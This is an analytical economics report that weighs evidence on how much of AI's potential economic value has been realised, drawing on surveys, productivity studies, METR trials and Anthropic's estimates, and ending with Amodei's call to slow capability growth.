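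Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to a buyer and what she pays for it. When a chatbot is free, the surplus is all of the benefit to the user. This surplus could be large, given how many people use free chatbots, but the surveys of firms and workers described here don't measure it.

The estimates also miss improvements in quality. Suppose the sales team used to look closely at 20 of its open deals each morning and now has Claude go through all 200. A worker asked how many hours AI had saved her could correctly answer none, because nobody would have read the other 180 by hand. Sales might rise later, but the executive filling in a questionnaire might credit a good product or a good year.

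Research may be another area where the benefits of AI lag behind its use. Carollo and colleagues think AI already appears to be speeding up research and development directly. If AI helps someone discover a drug or material sooner, people will benefit only once they can use it, which may be many years away.

The estimates leave out drawbacks as well as benefits. When a worker saves an hour by having AI write a report, a colleague may spend half an hour correcting it, and the worker is unlikely to subtract that time when she fills in a survey. Companies also spend money connecting their data and training their staff, and mistakes that nobody notices can be expensive. On balance, the estimates probably understate realised value because they omit free personal use, which is widespread, but it is hard to say by how much.

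### Why AI companies' revenue is a poor guide

Customers can gain more or less from AI than they pay for it, so AI companies' revenue doesn't directly measure its value. Revenue is still convenient when so much else is missing, because it is in dollars and up to date. It is also growing fast. By mid-2026, the companies that produce AI models made up a noticeable part of the US software industry's output, according to Carollo and colleagues.

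Evans, in a passage that Willison quoted, put the share of ChatGPT users who pay nothing at 90 percent or more. Even among those who pay, the price is a poor measure of use. OpenAI pointed out that power users and typical users can be on the same Plus plan, so a customer who uses seven times as much reasoning pays the same monthly fee.

Businesses often pay for AI before they know whether it will help. A company that buys a thousand licences adds the same amount to an AI company's sales whether its staff use them every day or mostly ignore them. Where customers pay by the amount of text a model generates, an agent that needs three attempts at a task brings in more revenue than one that gets it right the first time.

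Falling costs make revenue an even poorer measure of value. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods make models about three times more efficient each year. If competition forced an AI company to pass all of those savings on to customers, the price of a given piece of work would fall by two thirds in a year. Customers would then have to buy three times as much AI to keep the company's revenue level, and they might be getting far more value from it.

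When customers switch to Anthropic from another supplier, Anthropic's revenue rises, but the world gains only to the extent that its models are better or cheaper than the ones they replace. According to FRED Blog, Anthropic became the AI company paid by the most businesses in Ramp's data during 2026. Some of its growth may have come from businesses that had previously paid another company.

Repeat purchases are better evidence of AI's value than first purchases, because a company that renews its contract after a year of use presumably thinks AI is worth at least the price. The price is therefore a rough lower limit on AI's value to that customer, but a renewal doesn't establish an upper limit.

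## What stands between a capable model and its economic value

Amodei said the gap exists because few people know what AI can do and organisations have not caught up with it. Suppose, for example, that an online furniture retailer with 100 customer service employees wants an AI agent to handle late deliveries and refunds. The model it has bought can already read a complaint, look up an order and write a good reply, but the retailer has to spend on data, software, training and reorganisation before the model saves it any money. Economists call this spending complementary investment.

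### Data and permissions

To answer a customer whose sofa is late, the agent needs the order, the delivery company's tracking record and the refund rules. Many firms keep these in separate systems. eMarketer's *Salesforce and Anthropic bring CRM data and actions into Claude* describes this fragmentation as a constraint on business AI, because AI can't use information it can't access. If the retailer connects only its order system, the agent can confirm that the sofa left the warehouse but can't tell the customer where it is now, so the customer will ask for a person.

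A firm's rules can be harder to supply to a model than its records. An experienced employee may know that the firm always refunds the delivery charge when a sofa is more than two weeks late, although nobody wrote this down. SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce after Dreamforce* (2026) similarly argues that, with Salesforce's new tools, an agent may be able to build a screen for a task without understanding the business behind it. The article also cites interviews by the research firm Qualitate, in which most organisations were still testing Agentforce in pilots or proofs of concept.

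The retailer then has to decide what the agent may do. An agent that can only read records saves little time, because an employee must still issue every refund, but if the agent can issue refunds itself, its mistakes cost money. A limit of $50 per refund would be a reasonable compromise, but someone has to choose the limit, program it and take responsibility for it. As a precaution, Salesforce's plugin for Claude asks the seller to approve each change, so a seller has to be there.

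Requests that involve several departments are harder still. A refund for a damaged sofa may involve customer service, the warehouse and the accounts team. The software company Talkdesk found that 98 percent of organisations had deployed AI somewhere in their dealings with customers, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Companies are deploying AI in customer experience faster than they can make* (2026). Only 15 percent combined agents with coordination across departments to resolve requests from start to finish. Talkdesk sells that kind of coordination, so it has an interest in the 15 percent figure being low.

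### Reliability and checking

An agent that usually gets refunds right may still be hard to use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. Its coauthors include the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). One of the paper's measures is consistency. A tester gives the agent the same task many times and records the fraction of successful runs, p. The score for that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent's overall consistency score is the average across tasks.

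Suppose two agents each handle 80 percent of refund requests correctly. The first always succeeds on the same requests and always fails on the rest, so its consistency is 1. The second has an 80 percent chance of success on every request, so its consistency is 0.36. The retailer can learn which requests the first agent gets wrong and send those to its staff. With the second, any reply could be wrong, so someone may have to check them all.

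If nearly all of the second agent's wrong replies came with low confidence, the retailer's staff could read only the low-confidence ones. The paper therefore also measures predictability, including how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures.

Salesforce has run into this problem with its own customers. Adam Evans, who manages its AI business, told Fortune in 2025 that the hard part was creating agents "that scale, that do things consistently". Holmes and McLaughlin reported in *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined* that confidence had fallen inside the company, which had been promoting agents as a way to save money.

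Firms may also underestimate how much human checking AI needs. In February 2026 Careerminds, which helps laid-off workers find new jobs, surveyed 600 human resources staff who had taken part in layoffs. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026), 54.6 percent said AI-related layoffs had not been worth it because AI needed more human supervision than they had expected. Only 8.4 percent said the reorganisation had fully met expectations and they would do it the same way again.

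Customers can also undo the saving by refusing to deal with the agent. Tangermann (2026), in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*, describes a poll of 1,001 American adults commissioned by Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service. More than half said they had tried to get around a chatbot, but 85 percent said they would probably accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. If they meant it, more reliable agents would win most of them over.

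### New work for the staff

Once the agent takes the simple requests, the retailer's staff are left with angry customers and unusual cases. These take longer than the average request did before, so an agent that handles half of all requests removes less than half of the work. In a survey by the research firm Gartner (2026), 85 percent of customer service leaders said they were expanding their staff's responsibilities.

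Agents also create work. Someone has to write their instructions, update those instructions when, for example, a refund policy changes, and investigate the agents' failures. *AI agents at Dreamforce 2026* (Knight, 2026) reports that Asymbl, a company that says AI "digital workers" make up half its workforce, gives each one a human manager and performance targets. Asymbl puts their contribution to productivity at about $13 million this year, up from $5 million last year. If that is right, managing AI closely can pay off, but the managers' time is part of the cost.

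People also take time to learn what a tool can do. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that for nearly a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, hardly anyone used them. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began switching to them automatically. A better product can therefore replace some training, but it could not teach the retailer's staff when to overrule a refund, because that depends on the retailer's own policy.

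### Liability

The agent might promise a refund that the retailer's rules don't allow. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay.

A furniture shop can absorb a few mistaken refunds, but an insurer whose AI agent misdescribes a policy could lose far more. The insurer may therefore keep an employee involved even if the agent makes fewer mistakes than the employee does. It is hard to tell how much value firms forgo for this reason, since they rarely announce the products they decided against. AI companies also face legal risks. Herrera (2026) reported in *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry* that Benioff warned them to regulate themselves or get sued.

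### Lower costs or higher sales

If the agent works well, the retailer can cut staff or serve more customers with the staff it has. Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025 and found that 20 percent had cut staff because of AI, while 55 percent had kept staffing stable and handled more customers. The second group may have gained a good deal without reducing its wage bill.

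A year later the share that had cut staff was almost the same. Gibson (2026), in *AI’s effect on customer service headcount*, reports a Gartner survey of 275 leaders, 21 percent of whom had cut staff because of AI, by an average of 16.7 percent over 18 months. If all the firms were the same size, these cuts would equal about 3.5 percent of the whole group's workforce. Headcount may fall further as people leave, because 45 percent of the leaders reported a hiring freeze.

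Some firms cut staff too early. In 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that, after one month, its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff and would add $40 million to that year's profit. A little over a year later, its chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far, and Klarna began hiring again, according to 凤凰网. The assistant could handle many individual conversations, but the job also included calming customers down and knowing when to involve a manager.

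Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027. In the later survey that Gibson describes, 7 percent of all leaders had already rehired after earlier cuts, about a third as many as had cut staff because of AI. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that in some studies roughly a third of firms either rehired or regretted replacing workers.

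Salesforce saved much more by cutting its support workforce from about 9,000 people to about 5,000, according to CX Dive. Benioff credited AI agents. But Salesforce makes the agents, employs the engineers who can fix them and uses its own results as advertising. Fortune (2026) cited $100 million in annualised savings and influence on 3,200 sales opportunities, and added that very few companies could yet show as much.

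Knight reports that Salesforce now charges for its service agents only when they resolve a customer's issue without passing it to a person. This moves some of the risk of failure from the business using the agent to Salesforce. The furniture retailer would still have to pay to organise its data and train its staff, even if the agent failed.

### From one task to the whole firm

A large gain on one task can have a very small effect on a firm's accounts. For example, if delivery and refund requests take up 20 percent of the service staff's working time and the agent halves the time they need, it saves 10 percent of the staff's time.

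| Stage | Share of the staff's hours |
|---|---|
| Time spent on these requests before AI | 20% |
| Time freed when each takes half as long | 10% |
| Time left after staff spend 3% checking the agent | 7% |
| Time put to use, if half of it is wasted | 3.5% |

The last row matters because the freed time is spread across many employees. Saving 7 percent of 100 people's hours frees the equivalent of seven full-time jobs, but each person gains less than three hours a week, so the retailer can't simply cut seven jobs. It has to combine the spare hours by reassigning work, leaving vacancies unfilled or taking on more customers. If customer service wages are a tenth of the retailer's total costs, a 3.5 percent saving on them lowers total costs by 0.35 percent, before it pays for the AI.

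These numbers are invented, so it is a coincidence that 0.35 percent is close to the average productivity gain that executives reported, 0.29 percent. But the example shows that an employee who finishes a task in half the time and an executive who sees almost no difference could both be right.

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law for this kind of problem. If p is the share of the work that a tool speeds up, and s is how many times faster it makes that share, then:

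overall speed = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

With p at 20 percent and s at 2, the retailer's staff work 1.11 times as fast, ignoring checking and wasted time. If the agent answered these requests instantly, the staff would still work only 1.25 times as fast, because the other 80 percent of the work would take as long as before. Dubach (2026) applies the same reasoning to software. Writing code takes up 25 to 35 percent of software development, so doubling its speed improves the whole process by at most 15 to 25 percent.

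Amodei made a more optimistic calculation at Dreamforce in 2025. If AI wrote 90 percent of the code, engineers could concentrate on the hardest 10 percent or supervise the models, and would "end up being 10 times more productive", according to CX Today's *Dreamforce 2025*. The formula gives that result if writing code is the engineers' whole job and the AI's share takes them no time. If writing code is 30 percent of the job and AI writes 90 percent of the code, they work about 1.4 times as fast.

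Larger gains usually come from giving AI more kinds of work. If the retailer's agent halved the time needed for 60 percent of the work instead of 20 percent, it would free 30 percent of the hours, before subtracting the time spent on checking. Amdahl's law also assumes that the firm keeps doing the same work. But an agent might do work that no employee had time for, such as contacting every customer before a delivery runs late, and the benefit would then come from fewer cancelled orders.

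### METR's trials with software developers

Researchers have tested the gain from AI on individual tasks most carefully in software development. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers who maintained open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, though the developers believed it was making them 20 percent faster.

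That result is out of date because it describes the tools of February to June 2025. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who returned from the first trial finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. The estimate for the new recruits was 4 percent faster, with an interval from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower.

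METR considers these later estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made refusals more common. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the experiment missed many of the tasks where AI would help most. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

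The first trial is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of the time AI saves them, including those workers report in national surveys. But it is a poor guide to what AI can do for developers now. METR itself thought it likely that AI was speeding them up more in early 2026 than a year before.

### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity. The economic historian Paul David described the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but by 1900 electric motors provided only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s.

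In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who switched to electricity often just replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel. The greater gain came from giving each machine its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this meant rebuilding the factory, and few owners wanted to scrap one that still worked.

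A retailer that adds an agent to its existing customer service is like the factory owner who installed an electric motor but kept the old shafts. It might gain far more by changing how it takes orders and books deliveries, so that fewer customers need to complain. But a firm can rewrite software much faster than it can rebuild a factory, so while David's history of electrification helps explain how a long delay can happen, we can't use it to predict how long this one will last.

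Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a related idea in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When a major new technology arrives, firms put money and labour into better processes, staff training and other investments that statistics mostly don't count as output. At first, measured productivity falls or grows more slowly than true productivity. Later, those investments raise output, and measured productivity grows faster than true productivity. On a graph, this path looks like a J.

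Suppose the retailer's 100 service staff handle 10,000 requests a week. In the first year, five of them spend all their time writing down rules and testing the agent, so the team handles only 9,500. Its measured productivity has fallen by 5 percent, although the five have built something valuable. By the third year the team handles 11,000 requests a week, almost 16 percent more than in the first year, but some of that gain comes from first-year work that wasn't counted as output at the time.

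Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9 percent above the official level if the hidden investments that went with computer hardware and software were counted. This is a reason not to conclude from weak national figures that AI is worth little. But a firm whose AI agent never works goes through the same early dip in measured productivity, so the dip alone is not evidence that a gain will follow. It would be better evidence if firms that invested early later became more productive than similar firms that had not.

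### Help with adoption

Amodei and Benioff agreed at Dreamforce that many firms were at an early stage with AI and needed help turning it into concrete benefits, according to RT en Español. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Laura Alber, chief executive of the home-goods retailer Williams-Sonoma, a Salesforce customer, said she was "shocked that more people aren't adopting" AI agents.

Reluctance to use AI may also limit its value. In an undated Salesforce video, a speaker who meets many customers claims to be almost able to tell which ones want to use AI and which have been told to. The speaker says boards and chief executives press their technology teams to adopt it, and some people on those teams aren't comfortable with it yet.

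Firms that install Salesforce's products sell help with these problems. Sean Catlin of OSF Digital told Millward that customers wanted help finding the parts of their business where AI was most likely to pay off. One customer had a working prototype for registering new suppliers by the end of a one-day workshop. OSF told the customer's leaders that it could cut the process from 38 days to 18 in some areas. Catlin earns money from such projects, so he has a reason to stress the need for them. But AI companies are paying for similar help. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that OpenAI sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. It would have little reason to do this if customers could manage alone.

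### How long adoption will take

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the process to be slow. In World Bank conference slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades." By "normal" he and Kapoor mean that AI resembles other powerful general-purpose technologies such as electricity, not that its effects will be small.

They divide the path from invention to benefit into four stages. Developers improve the models, companies turn them into useful products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage can only move so fast, and a better model mainly speeds up the first. Their example of the last stage is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the delay in modernising it is plainly expensive.

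This is also why they reject *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and transforms the world within a few years. They argue that even AI that improved its own design would still face external obstacles. A cleverer agent at the retailer would still need someone to give it permission to issue refunds.

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it continuous with earlier technologies. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself, but an AI agent might read the retailer's old correspondence, work out the unwritten refund rules, write the software that connects the order and delivery systems, and test the result on last year's complaints. If agents can install and operate themselves, much of the complementary investment can be made cheaply and quickly.

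Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Amodei earlier in 2026, argued in a December 2025 essay that AI as capable as a human employee would spread very quickly, because it could read a firm's messages and files within minutes and share what other copies had learned. He therefore took slow adoption as a sign that the models still lacked important abilities, which would make their potential value smaller.

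The speed of adoption depends mainly on which obstacles an agent can remove by itself. Connecting data and writing instructions seem increasingly easy, since OSF built its prototype in a day and the Claude plugin replaced connections that Salesforce's customers had struggled to build. The retailer's managers still have to grant permissions, accept liability and decide what happens to 100 employees. They may decide quickly if they start losing customers to a competitor built around agents from the start. Such a competitor would be like the new factories that could adopt electric motors without scrapping old shafts. Decades therefore seems too long for online retail, where the records are already digital and a mistake usually costs a refund, but it is more plausible for air traffic control.

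## Whether 5 to 10 percent is a plausible figure

To check Amodei's figure, we need to divide AI's realised value by its potential value. Surveys give a rough idea of the realised value at work, but potential value is harder to estimate.

### Why nobody can observe potential value

The 5 to 10 percent figure depends on how much value AI could deliver if it were fully used, and nobody has seen an economy that uses it fully. The obvious way to estimate that value is to find the people or firms that use AI best and assume that everyone else could do as well.

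One firm's gains from AI may come at another's expense. If a furniture retailer uses AI to answer its customers faster, it may take sales from its rivals. If the rivals then do the same, sales return to where they were, leaving the saved labour and better service. A translator who works ten times as fast can earn far more as long as other translators are slow. Once they all speed up, the price of a translation falls, and customers probably won't want ten times as many. Multiplying the best user's gain by the number of possible users would therefore exaggerate potential value. It could also miss some gains, since a firm's AI agents can do more once its suppliers let agents access their records.

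Economists usually build estimates from individual tasks instead. They work out how much time or money AI saves on each kind of task, weight each task by its importance in the economy, and add up the results.

### Anthropic's estimate for current models

The estimate closest to Amodei's hypothetical freeze comes from his own company. In November 2025, Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic calculated how US labour productivity would change if the whole economy adopted current models over ten years, but neither the models nor people's skill with them improved. They estimated that it would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year, or about 19.5 percent over the decade.

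They started from 100,000 conversations with Claude. For each one, Claude estimated how long a professional would have needed without AI and how long the person had taken with it. The average task would have taken about 1.4 hours alone, and AI cut the time by about 80 percent. Tamkin and McCrory matched the conversations to tasks in the O*NET database and had Claude estimate how much of each occupation's time goes on each task. They then added up, over all tasks:

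occupation's share of US wages × task's share of the occupation's time × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Claude estimated, for example, that programmers spend 23 percent of their time writing and maintaining code. If AI makes that work five times as fast, ln(5) is about 1.61, and 23 percent of 1.61 is 0.37. If programmers earned 1 percent of all US wages, speeding up this task would raise the whole economy's productivity by about 0.37 percent.

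The study holds the models fixed, as Amodei did, but it understates their potential value because it does not measure full use. It excludes tasks that did not appear in the sample, even if Claude could do them well, as well as gains from reorganising firms and from faster research. It also assumes that people stay as skilled at using Claude as they were in autumn 2025, although Anthropic (2026) later found that more experienced users attempted more valuable tasks and were more likely to succeed.

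Other weaknesses make it look larger. Claude could not see the time people spent correcting its work after a conversation ended. Randomised trials, some with older models, mostly found smaller savings than 80 percent. Tamkin and McCrory list results of 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and some trials in which AI made people slower. People also tend to bring Claude the jobs they expect it to do well, but the calculation applies the same saving to every job of that type.

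Tamkin and McCrory checked some of Claude's time estimates against 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. The rank correlation between Claude's estimates and the real times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That is a good result, since Claude saw only a title and a short description of each task. But the test covered only one occupation, and it didn't check Claude's estimates of how long tasks take with Claude's help.

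### Unreliable answers, bottlenecks and rare tasks

Two months later, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) repeated the calculation in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* with a million conversations and a million records of businesses using Claude through its programming interface. They again got 1.8 points a year, but this does not independently confirm the first result. With a larger sample, they had to decide how rare a task could be and still count, and they chose a minimum of 200 conversations in a million because it reproduced the earlier figure. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would have given about 5 points a year, or 63 percent over a decade.

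The cut-off affects the result more than any other choice in the calculation, and it is hard to say which cut-off is right. A task that appears 15 times in a million conversations could be one that Claude does well but few people have thought of giving it, which is the kind of unused value Amodei was talking about. It could also be an odd request from a handful of people, which would be little evidence of how useful Claude would be to everyone in their occupation.

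Appel and colleagues allowed for Claude's failures by multiplying the saving on each task by Claude's success rate on that task. In conversations, Claude succeeded at about 70 percent of simple tasks and 66 percent of college-level tasks. The adjustment lowered the extra growth from 1.8 to 1.2 percentage points a year for conversations and to 1.0 for business use. It is appropriate for assessing Amodei's claim, because the potential of today's models does not include value they are too unreliable to deliver.

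They also considered bottlenecks. A teacher who plans lessons faster with AI still spends as long in the classroom. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily doing more of one task can make up for doing less of another. The original calculation uses a σ of 1. At 0.5, the formula for each occupation becomes Amdahl's law, in which the work that AI doesn't speed up takes as long as before. The programmers who write code five times as fast would then be about 23 percent more productive overall, instead of 45 percent. For the whole economy, Appel and colleagues found that a σ of 0.5 and the allowance for failures together reduce the extra growth to 0.8 points a year for conversations and 0.6 for business use.

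If σ is 1.5, workers can shift their time towards the tasks that AI speeds up most, and the extra growth is 2.2 to 2.6 points before allowing for failures. The right value of σ depends partly on employers, because a firm that keeps every job as it was will run into the bottlenecks, some of which it might avoid by reorganising.

### Acemoglu's lower forecast

The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a far lower number with the same basic method. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Anthropic's study calculates the gain in total factor productivity by multiplying the gain in labour productivity by about 0.6, so Acemoglu's forecast corresponds to a labour productivity gain of no more than about 1.1 percent.

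Acemoglu multiplied three quantities. He took about 20 percent of the economy's tasks to be exposed to AI, expected firms to find it profitable to use AI on about 23 percent of those within ten years, and put the average cost saving at about 14 percent. The estimate of savings came from early experiments with chatbots much weaker than the models of 2026.

Because of the 23 percent, the forecast already allows for limited adoption, so it does not measure potential value in Amodei's sense. If we used it as the denominator and workers' reports of their time savings are roughly right, AI would already have delivered all of its potential value or even twice as much, which makes no sense. Leaving out the 23 percent gives a better comparison, with gains of about 2.9 percent in total factor productivity and about 4.8 percent in labour productivity, the latter still only a quarter of Anthropic's original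 figure.

Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that their estimate of 1.8 points a year is towards the upper end of those that Filippucci, Gal and Schief compared in 2024.

### Working out the share

None of these studies divides realised value by potential value, so the shares below are this report's own rough arithmetic. They are based on three figures for realised value, which are the 0.29 percent productivity gain that executives reported, the 1.1 percent that Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated from workers' reports in 2025, and the 2.2 percent ceiling that workers' reports implied by mid-2026.

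| Estimate of potential value | Gain from full use | Share if realised gain is 0.29% | Share if 1.1% | Share if 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, original (1.8 points a year) | 19.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 11% |
| Appel and colleagues, conversations, allowing for failures (1.2) | 12.7% | 2.3% | 8.7% | 17% |
| The same for business use (1.0) | 10.5% | 2.8% | 10% | 21% |
| Business use, allowing for failures and bottlenecks (0.6) | 6.2% | 4.7% | 18% | 36% |
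| All tasks seen at least 15 times, no allowance for failures (5) | 63% | 0.5% | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| Acemoglu, without his limit on adoption | 4.8% | 6% | 23% | 46% |

With Anthropic's original estimate and the two figures from workers, the share is 5.6 to 11 percent, close to Amodei's range. Allowing for unreliable answers raises it to between 9 and 21 percent. With the executives' figure, most results are below 5 percent. The full table ranges from 0.5 to 46 percent, so the evidence is compatible with Amodei's figure, but also with 2 percent or 20 percent.

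If AI has raised labour productivity by 1.1 to 2.2 percent so far, and Amodei is right that this is 5 to 10 percent of what it could do, then full use of today's models would raise productivity by 11 to 44 percent. According to Anthropic's study, US labour productivity has grown by an average of 2.1 percent a year since 1947, so full use would equal 5 to 18 years of ordinary growth. Five years of growth seems quite believable for a technology that can do part of most office jobs. Eighteen years would be a lot to expect from today's models without further improvement, and would surely require firms to reorganise.

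If the executives are right about the realised gain, full use would add much less, 3 to 6 percent, or about one and a half to three years of growth. So someone who thinks AI has achieved very little so far can accept Amodei's percentage without believing that today's models could transform the economy.

### Why a match would not confirm the figure

The close match in the first row of the table is partly luck. The conversations date from the autumn of 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, but Amodei was speaking about the models of September 2026. The highest figure for realised value comes from the second quarter of 2026, when workers had better models. An estimate of potential value for the newer models would probably be larger, which would make the share smaller.

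The match may also be circular. The figure for potential value comes from Amodei's own company, and Claude supplied most of the estimates behind it. Appel and colleagues thank Amodei in their acknowledgements, so he very likely knew of this research. If he had it in mind at Dreamforce, the match would not be evidence that 5 to 10 percent is right.

A more serious problem is that the realised gain is based on workers' reports of time saved, while the potential gain is based on Claude's estimates. In the second quarter of 2026, workers used generative AI for 6.3 percent of their hours and said it saved them 2.2 percent. Without AI, the same work would have taken 8.5 percent of their hours, so by their account AI cut the time by about a quarter. Claude estimated a cut of 80 percent. If we use a quarter instead of 80 percent in Anthropic's formula, full use adds only about 3 percent to productivity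 over the decade, and the realised share rises to between a third and two thirds.

That is probably too high. Many people would save more than a quarter of their time if they used AI better, and Amodei counted those gains as part of the potential. But the calculation shows that the low share in the table depends heavily on the accuracy of workers' estimates of how much time AI has saved and Claude's estimates of how much AI could save.

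Finally, all of this concerns paid work, nearly all of it in the United States, whereas Amodei seems to have meant everyone who could benefit. We know even less about AI's potential value in private life, and we have no reason to think that people have realised the same share of it there.

### How better models can lower the share

Between 2024 and mid-2026, the time that American workers said they saved with AI grew from 1.6 to 2.2 percent of all hours, an increase of about 38 percent. If potential value grew by more than that, the realised share fell.

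The models improved a great deal. METR, the nonprofit that ran the trials with software developers, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50 percent success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, mostly in software.

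For comparison, Appel and colleagues cite METR horizons of 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 5 hours for Opus 4.5. Their own estimates of potential value rest on conversations from just before Opus 4.5 came out. Progress also seems to have sped up since then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a separate METR assessment of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty range was 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.)

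The trend in time horizons is fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves are less certain, and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times are systematically off.

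But a tenfold longer horizon does not mean tenfold potential value, or even a fixed amount of technical progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

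METR's tasks also differ from most jobs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are self-contained and well specified, so a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. Much of what an experienced employee does depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. Progress has also been weaker where success is a matter of judgement. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A manager who mostly makes such judgements may have gained much less from the newest models than a programmer has.

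The allowance for failures gives a rough idea of how much potential value may have grown. If Claude had become perfectly reliable at the tasks people gave it in November 2025, and nothing else had changed, the gain from full use would have risen by about half, from 12.7 to 19.5 percent. Any further increase would have to come from larger time savings or from tasks that models could not do before. There are probably many such tasks, at least in software, since models were far from able to complete 27-hour projects in 2025.

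The realised share has therefore probably fallen since 2024, though nobody has measured it. For the same reason, any estimate will quickly become outdated. If Amodei was right in September, the true figure could be below his range by the following spring without anyone using AI less.

### The speakers' commercial interest

Amodei and Benioff are business partners, and both profit if businesses use more AI. Audience members worried about missing 90 percent of AI's value could sign up for one of their products the same day. When Salesforce announced Claudeforce, it had said that it and Anthropic planned more integrations and that each would use more of the other's technology. At Dreamforce, Benioff said that about 7,000 of his employees already used internal tools connected to Anthropic's technology, according to RT en Español.

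This is a good reason to give Amodei's word little weight as evidence. He had a motive to name a low figure whether or not he had grounds for it. He could also have done so sincerely, because the range of defensible answers is so wide. Counting rare tasks, or assuming that every firm reorganises, is enough to bring the share below 5 percent.

Amodei's interest in selling Claude doesn't make the figure false, though, and it also gives him a reason not to make the claim. By saying that the world gets only 5 to 10 percent of the value, he admits that many customers have paid for AI and so far got little out of it. A cautious finance director might decide to wait. If Amodei had wanted only to sell more of Claude, he could have talked about customers who had already done well with it.

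Anthropic's researchers have also published results that make AI's potential look smaller. In January 2026 Appel and colleagues cut the company's headline estimate by a third for conversations and by almost half for business use, and showed that bottlenecks could reduce it further. Both reductions raise the share of the potential already realised. These results are a reason to trust Anthropic's research more than Amodei's remark, though outsiders cannot read the conversations the research is based on.

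The surveys of executives and the Danish earnings records both measured small gains from AI, and both come from researchers who don't sell it. There is no equally independent evidence that AI's potential value is large. The estimates that best fit Amodei's range come from his own company. Acemoglu's estimate, even without its limit on adoption, would put the realised share of potential value at 23 to 46 percent if workers are right about what they have gained, and at 6 percent if executives are.

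## What Amodei's call for a slowdown asks for

Three days before he gave the 5 to 10 percent figure, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He argued for the slowdown on safety grounds and said that progress "will still seem fast".

### What would slow down

Amodei wants new models to improve more slowly, but he ruled out halting training or technical progress. He wants companies to take enough time to align each model, which means making it act as its developers intend, and to build safeguards around it. Outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

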